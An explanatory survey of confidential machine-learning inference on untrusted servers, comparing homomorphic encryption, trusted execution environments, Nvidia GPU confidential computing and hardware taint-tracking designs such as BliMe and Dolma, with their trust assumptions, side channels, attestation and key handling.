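# Confidential machine-learning inference on untrusted servers with hardware taint tracking and accelerators

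## Why sending data to an inference server exposes it

Machine-learning inference means running a trained model on new input, such as an image to label or a prompt to answer. The largest models mostly run on servers the user doesn't own, so the user has to send the input to someone else's machine. Confidential inference aims to return the answer without letting the server's software learn the input. In one family of designs, the chip marks the user's data as secret, extends the mark to everything computed from that data, and blocks any operation that would reveal a marked value.

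A hospital may want to run a provider's image classifier on a chest scan. The provider treats the classifier as its property and will not share it or the code that runs it, so the hospital has to send the scan to the provider. Asokan's lecture slides, *Blinded Memory*, describe this as the normal arrangement, in which providers keep models and code behind a remote interface and clients expose sensitive data to them. A prompt typed into a chatbot is also sent to the provider. Legal privacy requirements can stop some clients from using such services at all, as *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions* (ElAtali, Jekel and colleagues, 2024) points out.

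### Who can read the data

Several parties can read data sent to an inference server. In *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) distinguish the owner of the data, the owner of the model and its program, and the owner of the computing platform, who has full control over the machine. If a hospital sends a scan for analysis, these could be the hospital, a small AI company and the cloud firm that rents servers to that company. The inference program must read the scan to process it. The operating system manages every program's memory and can read it too. So can the hypervisor, the layer of software that divides one physical machine among several customers. An intruder who exploits a bug in any of these layers can read whatever that layer could read.

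Conventional encryption protects the scan in transit over the network and at rest on the server's disk, but not while the model is processing it. The model has to multiply pixel values by its weights, and multiplying an encrypted pixel by a weight gives a result that decrypts to nothing useful. The server therefore decrypts the scan first, and the plaintext sits in its memory while the model runs. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) calls this third state "data in use" and notes that, without further protection, the host of the computation can directly access the incoming data.

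### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server run a whole model on data it cannot read and return an answer that only the client can open. The server never needs to decrypt the data, because adding or multiplying two ciphertexts gives a ciphertext of the sum or the product. CKKS, the scheme that researchers mostly use for language models, packs many numbers into each ciphertext and computes on them approximately. Every multiplication uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, and a slow step called bootstrapping restores it. These computations still take a long time. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports timings for a system that spreads them over several graphics processors (GPUs). BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, took 15.0 seconds on one Nvidia H100 and 4.94 seconds on eight. Llama-3-8B, a model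 with eight billion parameters, took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight to read in 128 private tokens (words or pieces of words), before producing any output. The single-GPU time is about three quarters of a second per token.

These figures are a large improvement. On an older A100 GPU, You and colleagues ran a BERT-Base computation in 24.6 seconds, compared with the 602 seconds reported for a 2025 system. They give no unencrypted time, but ElAtali (2025), in the University of Waterloo doctoral thesis *Hardware-Assisted Defenses for Data Integrity and Confidentiality*, reports that encrypted computation is generally orders of magnitude slower than unencrypted computation. ElAtali and colleagues say this is also true when the encrypted computation runs on a chip designed for it and the plaintext computation runs on an ordinary processor. Secure multi-party computation splits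 data among several parties so that none of them sees all of it. It is slow for a different reason, which Asokan gives as network traffic.

### Trusted execution environments

Hardware isolation is much faster. A trusted execution environment isolates code and data so that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change them. Intel's version, SGX, encrypts an isolated program's data whenever it leaves the processor chip. Arm's TrustZone divides the processor's state into a secure and a non-secure world, and Nvidia offers confidential computing on its GPUs. The client can check for itself that the isolation exists through remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware. This statement proves that the chip holds a key the manufacturer embedded in it, and includes a fingerprint of the code the chip has loaded, which the client compares with the one it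 expects.

Comparing fingerprints helps the client only to the extent that it knows the code behind them. ElAtali and colleagues name two common cases in which that knowledge is insufficient. In one, the client uses a service whose code it cannot see. The hospital, for example, could learn from a matching fingerprint that the provider is running the same program as last week, but not what that program does with scans. In the other, the client knows the code but cannot guarantee that it is free of bugs, and an attacker who finds a bug may be able to take over the program from within.

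Both cases are serious because the isolation only keeps outsiders from looking in. The code inside can still send data out, because the design treats that code as trusted, so a program inside the environment can copy the scan to the network. Some systems try to prevent this in software. Duy and colleagues describe one, Ryoan, which runs untrusted data-processing modules in containers to keep them from leaking information. The client then has to trust the container software to work correctly, though no longer the provider's whole program.

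### Side channels

Suppose the provider is honest and its code has no bugs of the usual kind. The scan can still leak through a side channel, an unintended output that reveals something about the data. Running time is one and the pattern of memory accesses is another. (Power consumption and electromagnetic radiation are also side channels, but an attacker generally needs physical access to measure them.)

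The simplest leak is a branch that depends on a secret. If a program does extra work only when a secret bit is 1, its running time depends on the bit. ElAtali and colleagues recount that in early implementations of RSA, a widely used encryption method, the time spent on each bit of the private key depended on its value. An observer could work out from the total time how many of the bits were ones, and use that to help recover the key. Neural networks contain the same kind of branch. Software often implements ReLU, one of their most common functions, by testing a number's sign and branching to keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

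The memory addresses a program reads can also reveal secrets. If a program uses a secret number to choose which table entry to read, the choice leaves a trace in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and is shared between programs. With the published Prime+Probe attack, another program can recover information about the secret from that trace. The attacker must run code that shares a cache with the victim, which someone who controls the server can do.

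The standard defence is data-oblivious code, also called constant-time code: code whose branches, memory addresses and running time do not depend on secret values. To choose between *a* and *b* according to a secret bit *s*, the program computes both and combines them:

x = s·a + (1 − s)·b

The processor carries out the same instructions whether *s* is 0 or 1. To read a secret position in a table of *n* entries, the program reads every entry and masks out all but the one at that position, which turns one memory access into *n*. Some instructions take longer for some operands than for others, so the programmer has to replace them with sequences that always take the same time.

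Cryptographers have written code this way for years, but it is hard to get right. ElAtali explains that a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may remove operations that look redundant but exist only to hide a secret, or may add a branch that depends on a secret. These mistakes don't crash the program or make its answers wrong, so they can go unnoticed until someone exploits them. One maintained list of tools for checking constant-time code has 55 entries, which suggests that no single tool has solved the problem. A more basic difficulty is that writing data-oblivious code is up to the programmer, and the hospital cannot see whether the provider's programmers did it. Something outside the program would have to enforce it, but ElAtali and colleagues reported in 2024 that commercial trusted execution environments treated side channels as out of scope.

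### Taint tracking

Taint tracking, also called dynamic information flow tracking (DIFT), marks some data as tainted and carries the mark to everything computed from it while a program runs. The early systems marked input from possible attackers to detect when it was about to take control of a program, a purpose nearly opposite to keeping secrets.

Hardware and software versions of taint tracking appeared at about the same time. In *Secure Program Execution via Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (2004), Suh, Lee and colleagues gave each register and each byte of memory a one-bit tag. The operating system set the tag on input from untrusted channels, the processor copied it to results, and an attempt to jump to a tainted address raised an alarm. The average slowdown was 1.1%. In *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (2005), Newsome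 and Song did much the same without special hardware. Their tool, TaintCheck, added taint-tracking code to a program's instructions as it ran. It worked on ordinary programs without their source code, but the unoptimised prototype made servers run 1.5 to 40 times slower.

Neither system would have protected the hospital's scan. Suh and colleagues assumed that programs might be buggy but were not malicious. Newsome and Song chose not to track the processor's condition flags, the bits that record the outcome of a comparison and determine which way the next branch goes, because untrusted data influences them in normal use. That choice is sensible for catching intruders, but it doesn't protect secrets, because a branch on a secret can leak it. For example, suppose *j* starts at 0 and a program runs "if *i* then set *j* to 1". When *i* is false, no instruction writes to *j*, yet anyone who sees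 that *j* is still 0 learns *i*. This kind of leak is called an implicit flow. Denning and Denning showed in 1977 that no procedure can detect all implicit flows in arbitrary programs, because it would also have to solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops.

Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues (2009), in *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up*, got round this result by tracking taint below the level of instructions. In their method, gate-level information flow tracking or GLIFT, every logic gate on the chip has a companion circuit that computes the taint of its output. At that level implicit flows and timing look like any other signal. It also allows more precision. Earlier trackers tainted a result if any input was tainted, but an AND gate with a 0 on one input gives 0 whatever the other input is, so a taint on the other input has no way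 through. For inputs *a* and *b* with taint bits *aₜ* and *bₜ*, the exact rule for the output's taint is:

oₜ = (aₜ AND bₜ) OR (aₜ AND b) OR (bₜ AND a)

Designers can build the tracking for larger circuits by connecting these companion circuits in the same way as the original gates. The result never misses a flow, but it sometimes reports one that does not exist.

To make the tracking complete, Tiwari and colleagues had to build a processor with no general branches and only bounded loops, which was enough for public-key encryption. *GLIFT at a High Level*, a later account from the group at UC Santa Barbara, calls it a "very restricted and generally horrible little processor" and puts the overhead at around 1.7 times when the tracking logic is built into the finished chip. Later papers from the group reduced the overhead to 2%, and some of its work uses the method only to check a design before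 manufacture, which adds nothing to the finished chip. Other researchers still find gate-level tracking heavy. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on power leakage in processors, notes that the extra logic doubles the size of the design in one such use. *LLM-IFT* (2025) calls the method impractical for large chips, which is why newer tools track information through larger blocks of circuitry.

A processor can prevent implicit flows by refusing every branch on a tainted value, so that the choice of branch can't leak information. This takes less overhead than tracking the flows. One processor design, OISA, had already applied hardware tags to secrets along these lines, but it included an instruction that removes the taint so that a program can release its results. As ElAtali argues, this assumes the program is trustworthy, and a hostile provider could use the instruction on the scan.

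Two later designs from ElAtali's group, BliMe for processors and Dolma for a matrix accelerator, take that power away from the software. The client sends its data encrypted, and the hardware decrypts and taints it in a single step. The provider's code can then compute on the data even if no one has inspected the code. If the code tries to put a tainted value where an outsider could see it, or to let one affect a branch, a memory address or the program's running time, the processor refuses the instruction and raises a fault, which stops the program. Results lose their taint only when the hardware encrypts them with the client's key. The hospital has to trust the chip, but the provider doesn't have to reveal its secrets. The provider's inference code must also run to the end under these rules. A ReLU written as a branch on the scan's pixels, for example, would cause a fault at the first branch.

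## What each design asks the client to trust

Every design for confidential inference requires the client to trust something on the server. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the client's data to stay secret. The threat model specifies what an attacker may control and which kinds of attack the design does not try to prevent. Two designs can both keep the hospital's scan secret, but under different assumptions. One may assume that the inference program is not malicious, and the other that nobody is tapping the wires.

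This section compares six designs. Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, which customers can already use, runs the whole inference program in an isolated virtual machine and extends the isolation to a GPU. OISA taints secrets in the processor but relies on a trusted program to release the results. BliMe, for processors, and Dolma, for a matrix accelerator, do not require trust in the program. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GIFT, a software monitor that records where each user's data is in GPU memory while a server runs a language model for many users at once. GIFT-CC runs the same monitor under GPU confidential computing. BLACKOUT, from ElAtali's group, adds rules like BliMe's to CHERI, a processor architecture in which each pointer includes limits on the memory it can access.

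All six designs require the client to trust the chip, so the table has no column for it. "Hostile" marks a part that an attacker may control without exposing the data. "Trusted" marks a part whose failure could expose the data, including parts that the designers assumed nobody would attack.

| Design | Application code | Operating system and hypervisor | Driver and firmware | Link to accelerator | Memory bus | Other clients |
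|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU confidential computing | Trusted | Server's own: hostile. Inside the virtual machine: trusted | Trusted | Hostile | Hostile outside the GPU, trusted inside it | Hostile in other virtual machines; no separation within one service |
| OISA | Trusted | Needs separate protection | Needs separate protection | No accelerator | Needs separate protection | Hostile |
| BliMe with Dolma | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile, except attestation software | Trusted | Trusted | Hostile |
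| GIFT | Hostile, except the monitor | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Hostile |
| GIFT-CC | Hostile, except the monitor | Server's own: hostile | Trusted | Hostile | Hostile outside the GPU, trusted inside it | Hostile |
| BLACKOUT | Trusted, though a program can wall off parts of itself | Trusted | Trusted | No accelerator | Trusted | Hostile |

Nvidia's GPU confidential computing requires the client to trust the code but not the wires that carry its data, and BliMe with Dolma requires roughly the reverse. A hospital that worries mostly about the cloud firm's staff would want Nvidia's design, and one that worries mostly about the company that wrote the classifier would want BliMe with Dolma.

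### GPU confidential computing

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that a GPU can provide this protection only together with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV. The provider's inference program runs inside the virtual machine, along with its own operating system and the Nvidia driver. The cloud firm can still start the machine or shut it down, but it can't read the memory.

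On the GPU, the client's data stays in a protected region of memory. A firewall stops the rest of the server from reading that region over PCIe, the bus that connects the processor to the GPU. The GPU also restricts its own programs, called kernels. Once a compute unit running a kernel has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks it from all memory outside that region, so the kernel can't directly copy the client's data to unprotected memory.

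The processor and the GPU cannot read each other's private memory, so they exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the cloud firm can also read. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the scan and puts the ciphertext in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results come back the same way. The driver and the GPU establish a shared secret at start-up. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different engines and directions. Each channel also counts its messages, so a replayed copy of an old ciphertext fails the check.

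Data inside the GPU's memory is not encrypted. The reason, according to Yang, Sonji and Jog in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, is that the memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, with connections so small that an attacker is unlikely to be able to tap them. They call this an assumption, and the whole design depends on it.

Their list of what the client must trust includes the processor and GPU packages, the firmware on both, the Nvidia driver, and the TDX module, which is software signed by Intel that stands between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. For an inference service, the list should also include the guest operating system and the serving software, which are large. Shi and colleagues count 146,000 lines of code in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and 2.4 million in PyTorch, the library beneath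 it. They found 31 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities for vLLM and 18 for PyTorch. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine through one of these bugs is inside the protected area, where the encryption on the wires doesn't help. The isolation around the virtual machine has also had flaws, and Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's versions, which the manufacturers have to fix with firmware and microcode updates.

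GPU confidential computing also does not separate users of the same service from one another. In 2023 a caching bug let some ChatGPT users see other users' chat titles and histories. A confidential virtual machine would not have prevented this, because the users' data would have been inside the same trusted program. GIFT deals with this kind of leak between users.

### What outside researchers could check

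Nvidia publishes only outlines of how this works. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to reconstruct the rest and presented the results at MLSys 2026. They used one H100 with AMD processors because their server did not support confidential computing across several GPUs.

Two of Nvidia's drivers are open source, so the researchers could add logging to see what the drivers sent to the GPU. They could also read the shared memory from the hypervisor's side, as a dishonest cloud firm would. They could not read the firmware inside the GPU, or the source code of the CUDA runtime and its user-mode driver, which programs use to launch kernels and move data. For these, they watched the calls going in and out and compared them with Nvidia's patents. The sources sometimes conflicted; for instance, an Nvidia talk and the company's patents name different engines on the chip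 as the one that sets up confidential mode.

The firewall mostly worked as Nvidia describes. The researchers wrote a program to read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte control register space from outside. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned values. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned error codes, and 1,042 reads, or 0.02%, returned values. Nobody outside Nvidia knows what all 1,042 fields do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why they need to stay visible.

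They then followed six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path for management commands, the driver encrypts the contents but leaves the surrounding queue information in plaintext, so a hostile server can watch the commands' progress and may be able to reorder or repeat them. The time some memory transfers take depends on their size. Some signals that show when the GPU has finished a task, including wiping memory, are unprotected. The researchers judged one further exposure, a counter that changes when a program makes a memory error, to be low risk. None of this reveals a prompt or a scan directly, but it could help someone infer what the GPU is doing. The researchers reported all of it to Nvidia.

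The sixth path, CUDA's own, carries the user's data and the model's weights. The researchers marked its security as unknown because the code that handles it is closed. They reasoned about how it ought to work and saw it fetch the right kinds of keys, but they could not confirm that it protects everything it should. This is the path that matters most to the hospital, and the best outside study of the deployed design leaves its security open. That isn't evidence of a flaw, but a client who relies on this path has to trust Nvidia that it is secure.

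Larger servers also require the client to trust the software that controls the switches between GPUs. On machines with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs, the cloud firm runs this software and can give different customers groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026) point out in *The Serialized Bridge* that a customer can check the processor and the GPUs by remote attestation but cannot yet check the switch software, its settings or the routes it has programmed.

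### What it costs

Yin and Wang write for Phala, a vendor of confidential computing services. They found that a B300 in confidential mode ran matrix multiplication at 0.998 times its normal speed but served language models 13 to 27% slower. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the virtual machine and the GPU. Sustained transfers to the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second, and each copy took about 330 microseconds to set up, regardless of its size. Copies that normally overlap also had to wait for each other.

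The slowdown depends on how often a workload makes that crossing. At a low, fixed rate of requests, the server slowed by only 1.1%. A heavily loaded mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token, slowed by 27.6%. Restoring a saved conversation from the processor's memory increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. These results come from single runs on hardware available for a limited time, so the large effects are more reliable than the exact values.

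Asad and Grunseid (2026) report a much smaller figure in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They write for Confidential.ai, which is also a vendor, and tested B200 GPUs. They found a serving overhead of about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with some standard set-ups. Training on eight GPUs had an overhead of 10 to 13%, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data with one another.

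Both papers identify the same cause for the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid found that the processor needed 15.7 microseconds to launch a kernel in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. A test program that launched about 181 kernels per step of text generation ran 2.41 times slower. When they recorded the whole step as a single graph, which the processor submits once, the slowdown fell to 1.04 times. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss on one workload by changing a single scheduling setting. The two sets of figures therefore differ mostly in which software counts as normal, and a provider that uses the standard version without adjusting it should expect a slowdown nearer the higher numbers.

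Nvidia says that inference on these GPUs reaches up to 98% of normal speed, which fits the best cases but doesn't show how much other workloads slow down. Yang and colleagues, independent researchers at the University of Virginia, saw the same pattern on the older H100. Kernels ran at nearly full speed once their data was on the GPU, while launches and copies took longer. But programs that let the GPU fetch data from the processor's memory on demand slowed drastically because every fetch needed encryption.

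### Other isolated accelerators

Nvidia's design is one of many that extend a trusted execution environment to an accelerator. *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examines 51 of them, 41 of which date from 2022 or later. It sorts the designs by whether the controlling part sits in privileged software on the processor, in the accelerator or extra hardware on the bus (as in Nvidia's design), or is divided between the two.

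Most of the designs in the survey need a sizeable trusted computing base, and many don't encrypt memory, so they can't resist an attacker with physical access. Most of the attestation schemes lack some of the support they need to be reliable. Only 12 of the 51 teams released their source code, and 43 of the designs work with just one type of accelerator.

Wang and colleagues list the task's code among the things such an environment must protect, along with the input data and the model's parameters. This is the right choice when the client wrote the code or the provider wants to hide it from the cloud firm. The hospital instead needs protection from the code, which it fears might steal its data, so this choice doesn't suit it.

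### Trusting only the hardware

ElAtali and colleagues define Dolma's trusted computing base as the BliMe processor, the accelerator, and the interconnect between them. They assume that nobody can read or change data on the interconnect, and that BliMe can securely perform remote attestation and manage the clients' keys and the associated taint tags. They treat all the software on the server as hostile, including the operating system and the program that processes the data. They exclude attacks that need intrusive physical access, such as tapping a bus.

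Within those limits, the client doesn't have to trust the millions of lines of code in PyTorch and the serving software, which can be buggy or malicious. GIFT achieves part of this in software. It treats the serving program as hostile and trusts a 5,600-line monitor that runs in its own virtual machine. The full trusted base is larger, since the monitor operates the GPU and so presumably needs Nvidia's driver alongside it. In plain GIFT, the client also trusts the operating system and hypervisor. GIFT-CC removes the need to trust the server's own operating system and hypervisor, but neither version covers side channels.

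With BliMe, everything depends on the chip's manufacturer. If the circuit that carries the taint tags has a mistake, no software layer behind it will catch the leak. The hospital can use attestation to confirm that the chip is genuine, but it has no practical way to check that the chip is correct. A mistake in a finished circuit is also harder to repair than one in a program. ElAtali concedes in the thesis that BliMe's changes make a processor more complex to design and verify, and that manufacturers would have to weigh this before adopting them.

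The thesis rates BliMe's confidentiality as similar to that of fully homomorphic encryption, which seems fair for attacks by hostile software. But a BliMe client must trust the server's chip, whereas a client who uses homomorphic encryption need not, because the chip never holds the plaintext.

The provider's secrets get less protection than the client's. Dolma taints the client's scan but usually not the model, so the server's software can read the weights. This is fine if the provider owns the server, but a small AI company that rents its servers would expose its model to the cloud firm. GPU confidential computing suits that company better because it keeps both weights and prompts inside the protected area.

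### Secrecy without a guarantee of the right answer

BliMe's security goal is that nobody except the client can infer anything about the client's data other than its length. BliMe doesn't guarantee integrity, which would mean that nobody could tamper with the data or the computation. A hostile provider couldn't read the hospital's scan, but it could run the wrong model on it, or return "healthy" for every scan, without violating BliMe's security goal. GIFT doesn't guarantee the integrity of results either, because it assumes that users will notice answers that are badly wrong. Someone chatting with a language model might notice, but the hospital probably wouldn't, because a wrong label looks exactly like a right one.

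ElAtali describes a three-way trade-off among existing designs, in which each kind gives up one of three desirable properties.

| Design | Integrity | Side-channel protection | Safe with a hostile operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional trusted execution environment | Yes | No | Yes |
| BliMe | No | Yes | Yes |
| BLACKOUT | Yes | Yes | No |

Conventional trusted execution environments such as Intel's SGX leave side channels open. BLACKOUT closes them, and CHERI's limits on pointers prevent a bug in one part of a program from overwriting another part's data. But the operating system decides which physical memory each program's addresses refer to, and a hostile operating system could change that mapping to get at secret data.

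"Integrity" has two meanings in this table. In SGX it mainly means running the program the client expects, without interference. In BLACKOUT it concerns memory errors, so BLACKOUT does not stop a program from computing the wrong result if no memory error occurs. The table is therefore a fair description of existing designs but weaker evidence of what could be built, and ElAtali doesn't present it as a general rule. ElAtali expects that simply stacking the designs would be too slow, and leaves finding a combination without the overlapping checks to future work.

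Integrity is harder to guarantee when no software is trusted. To keep data secret, a processor only has to check whether each instruction would expose a tainted value, and it can do this without knowing what the program is for. Correctness, however, depends on what the program was meant to compute. Adding two tainted numbers is a legal instruction in both a good classifier and a fraudulent one, so hardware needs something to compare the computation with before it can guarantee a right answer.

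ElAtali suggests three ways to supply this. The chip could let only approved code process the data, with the code identified by a cryptographic fingerprint, as in SGX. It could record the computation as it runs and let the client verify the record through remote attestation. The client could also check the answer itself when the problem has a solution that is quick to check.

Only the last of these needs no trusted software on the server, and it works well where the client can check the answer. Someone who asks a server for the factors of a large number can multiply them together. A diagnosis has no such check, particularly for a hospital that doesn't have the model. The other two require someone to say which program or record is the right one, so the client must again trust some software. This trust would cover less than it does in SGX, because if taint tracking stayed in force, a bug in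 the approved program could make the hospital's answer wrong without revealing the scan.

A design can provide integrity when the operating system is hostile, as SGX shows, and even when the client trusts no software, provided the answer is easy to check. Neither case covers ordinary inference if the client also distrusts the inference program. The hospital can keep its scan secret from a program that nobody has vouched for, but it has no grounds to believe the diagnosis.

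## How client data enters and leaves the server

Suppose the hospital sends its scan to a server with a BliMe processor and a Dolma accelerator. The provider's software handles the scan only as ciphertext or tainted data. *BliMe* (ElAtali, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) adds two pieces of hardware to the taint-tracking processor: a hardware security module and an encryption engine. The security module is a separate component with a fixed set of functions, and it deals with the client before any data arrives. It shares few resources with the processor, so it is less exposed to side channels. The encryption engine decrypts incoming data and encrypts outgoing results.

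| Step | What happens | What the server's software has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake | The client checks the hardware and agrees a session key with the security module | Messages that don't reveal the key |
| Key delivery | The security module gives the encryption engine the key and a taint tag for this client | At most a locked copy of the key |
| Upload | The client encrypts the scan and sends it | Ciphertext |
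| Import | The engine decrypts the scan and taints it in one step | A tainted scan |
| Computation | The software runs the model on the processor and Dolma | A tainted result |
| Export | The engine encrypts the result and removes the taint in one step | Ciphertext |
| Download | The client decrypts the result | Nothing new |

### Checking the hardware

Remote attestation comes first, because the hospital shouldn't send any data until it knows what will receive it. In BliMe, attestation uses a key that the manufacturer embedded in the security module to prove that the module is genuine. It also confirms that the module sits in a server whose hardware includes BliMe.

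Neither fact concerns software, whereas a trusted execution environment also attests its code, which the client checks against a list of approved fingerprints. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a 2026 paper, notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, the manufacturer's attestation service and how up to date the list is. The hospital needs no such list for the classifier on a BliMe server, because the processor applies the same rules to whatever code runs.

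The accelerator needs its own check because a dishonest provider could otherwise connect a genuine BliMe processor to an ordinary accelerator that ignores taint tags. Dolma therefore contains a second root of trust, an embedded way to prove that it is genuine, and the handshake covers both chips. ElAtali writes that this assures the client that a genuine processor is connected to a genuine accelerator.

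For that to hold, the two proofs must be linked, since they could otherwise come from different machines. ElAtali does not explain how to link them. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a method for hardware already on sale. Nvidia's attestation tool produces a signed report on the GPUs, and software in the confidential virtual machine places that report inside the processor's signed statement, so one signature covers both. This method relies on trusted software to collect the GPU report, but a BliMe server has no trusted software.

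### Agreeing a session key

At the end of attestation, the hospital and the security module agree a session key, a secret that they use only for this session. They can do this over a channel that the provider's software controls. In the best-known method, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a public number *g* and a large prime *p*. The hospital picks a secret *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*, and the module picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

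(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ (mod p)

An eavesdropper who sees both messages has no practical way to compute it. BliMe does not depend on this particular method.

With key agreement alone, the hospital can't tell who is at the other end, so the attestation has to cover this exchange. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that in today's confidential services, a valid identity and a valid attestation are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes relay attacks, in which an attacker sits between the client and genuine hardware and reads the traffic. Schemes that tie the attestation only to a fresh random number are vulnerable to these attacks. If the attestation includes something specific to the session, such as the server's certificate, the attacker also needs a private key from inside the protected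 hardware, and *TEE Anchor* assumes that getting one takes a physical attack.

The BliMe paper assumes in its security argument that the key agreement withstands active attackers, who can change messages as well as read them, but it doesn't work through this problem. If the assumption is true, only the hospital and the security module have the session key.

The module then passes the key to the encryption engine, together with a taint tag, a number such as 7 that identifies the hospital. The simplest way to protect the transfer is to seal the key, or encrypt it with another key that only the module and the engine hold. The server's software could then carry the sealed key without being able to open it.

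### Import

The hospital encrypts the scan with the session key and sends it to the provider's program, which calls the engine's import operation. The engine decrypts the scan and writes the pixels to memory with tag 7. The import is atomic, meaning that no other operation can access its partial results.

Decrypting and tainting the scan are a single operation, so decryption always produces tainted data, even if every program on the server is hostile. If they were separate instructions, the scan would sit in memory as ordinary plaintext between them, and the operating system could pause the program there and copy the scan. A dishonest program could also leave out the tainting. The taint tags sit in a region of memory that software can't access, so a program can't clear a tag by writing a zero over it.

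The program can now run the classifier by sending commands to Dolma, which reads the tainted pixels directly from memory and combines them with the provider's untainted weights. The resulting label, "healthy" or "pneumonia", also has tag 7. The hospital can send more scans in the same session without repeating the handshake.

### Export

The program can't send the tainted label to the hospital directly, because BliMe blocks tainted data from reaching the network card. It has to call the engine's export operation, which encrypts the label with the hospital's session key and sets the tag on the ciphertext to zero. The program can then send the ciphertext like any other data. Removing the taint is safe because only the hospital can decrypt the ciphertext.

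Export has to be atomic as well. If the engine removed the taint before encrypting, the software could read the label in between. If it encrypted first and removed the taint later, the ciphertext would still be tainted in the meantime, because the processor computed it from tainted data. The software would then need another instruction to clear the tag, and a program could also use that instruction on the scan itself.

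For this reason, BliMe gives software no instruction that only removes taint. OISA has one and relies on the application to use it properly. In principle, the client could use remote attestation to check the application first, but ElAtali considers this neither realistic nor scalable for arbitrary third-party code. Attestation also wouldn't help if the approved application had a bug that let an attacker use the instruction.

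### Why the key must match the tag

A server has many clients at once, and one of them may be an attacker who opened an account and so has a valid session key. If the software could choose the key for export, it could encrypt the hospital's label with the attacker's key, and the attacker could read it. The engine prevents this by encrypting tainted data only with the session key for its tag, so data with tag 7 can leave only under the hospital's key. This works only if every result has a single owner, so the processor raises a fault when an instruction tries to combine data from two clients.

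The original formal model of BliMe did not cover leaks from one client to another. *Formally verified confidentiality guarantees for a Blinded Memory SoC model* (Sadri Sinaki and Gunn, 2024) corrected the model's definition of safety to include them.

### Why the encryption must resist chosen plaintexts

The server's software controls what is exported and how often, and it may already have a list of the possible answers. If the cipher always turned "healthy" into the same ciphertext, a repeat of that ciphertext would reveal the diagnosis to software that had seen it before, without any decryption.

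The encryption therefore has to be secure against adaptive chosen-plaintext attacks. This means that an attacker who can have any messages encrypted, choosing each one after seeing the earlier ciphertexts, still cannot tell which of two messages a new ciphertext contains. Ciphers usually achieve this by mixing in a number that never repeats under the same key, so that two encryptions of "healthy" look unrelated.

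BliMe's prototype uses ChaCha20, a stream cipher. It generates a long stream of random-looking bits, *k*, from the key and such a number, and combines the stream with the message *m* by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

c = m ⊕ k

If the engine used the same stream for two messages, the streams would cancel out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The engine must never reuse a keystream, because anyone who knew one of the two messages encrypted with it could work out the other. The BliMe paper's protocol summary also shows separate keys for incoming data and outgoing results, so the two directions use different keystreams.

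Finally, the hospital decrypts the label. BliMe specifies authenticated encryption, which also lets the recipient detect any change to the ciphertext in transit, but doesn't show that the program ran the right classifier.

### How many clients a server can serve

An *n*-bit tag can take 2ⁿ values. Zero means public, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 values for clients. A one-bit tag can only distinguish tainted data from public data, while an eight-bit tag can distinguish 255 clients at once.

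The eight-bit version of BliMe attaches one tag to every 64 bits of data, which adds 8/64, or 12.5%, to the memory needed. Sixteen-bit tags on the same blocks would support 65,535 clients and add 25%. Each extra bit roughly doubles the number of clients, so the memory overhead grows much more slowly than the client count. ElAtali suggests letting the operator choose the tag size when the server starts.

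The prototype used far more memory for eight-bit tags than the design's 12.5%. In tests published in 2024, the eight-bit version needed 14 GiB of memory to give programs 7 GiB. ElAtali and colleagues attribute this to Chipyard, the toolkit they used to build the chip, whose memory system reads data in blocks of eight 64-bit words. As a result, each tag effectively took up 64 bits, as much as the data it described. The one-bit version, which had one tag bit for every byte, needed 8 GiB to give programs the same 7 GiB.

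A popular service could easily have more than 255 clients at once. ElAtali also suggests letting several clients share a tag value. The hardware can't distinguish clients that share a tag, so an operating system has to keep them apart. Whenever the processor switches from one client's program to another's, the operating system saves the current session key, which the engine provides in sealed form, and gives the engine the next client's sealed key. The operating system never has access to an unencrypted key, but it must load the right sealed key, or the engine could encrypt the hospital's label for another client. It must also stop programs from passing tainted data to one another.

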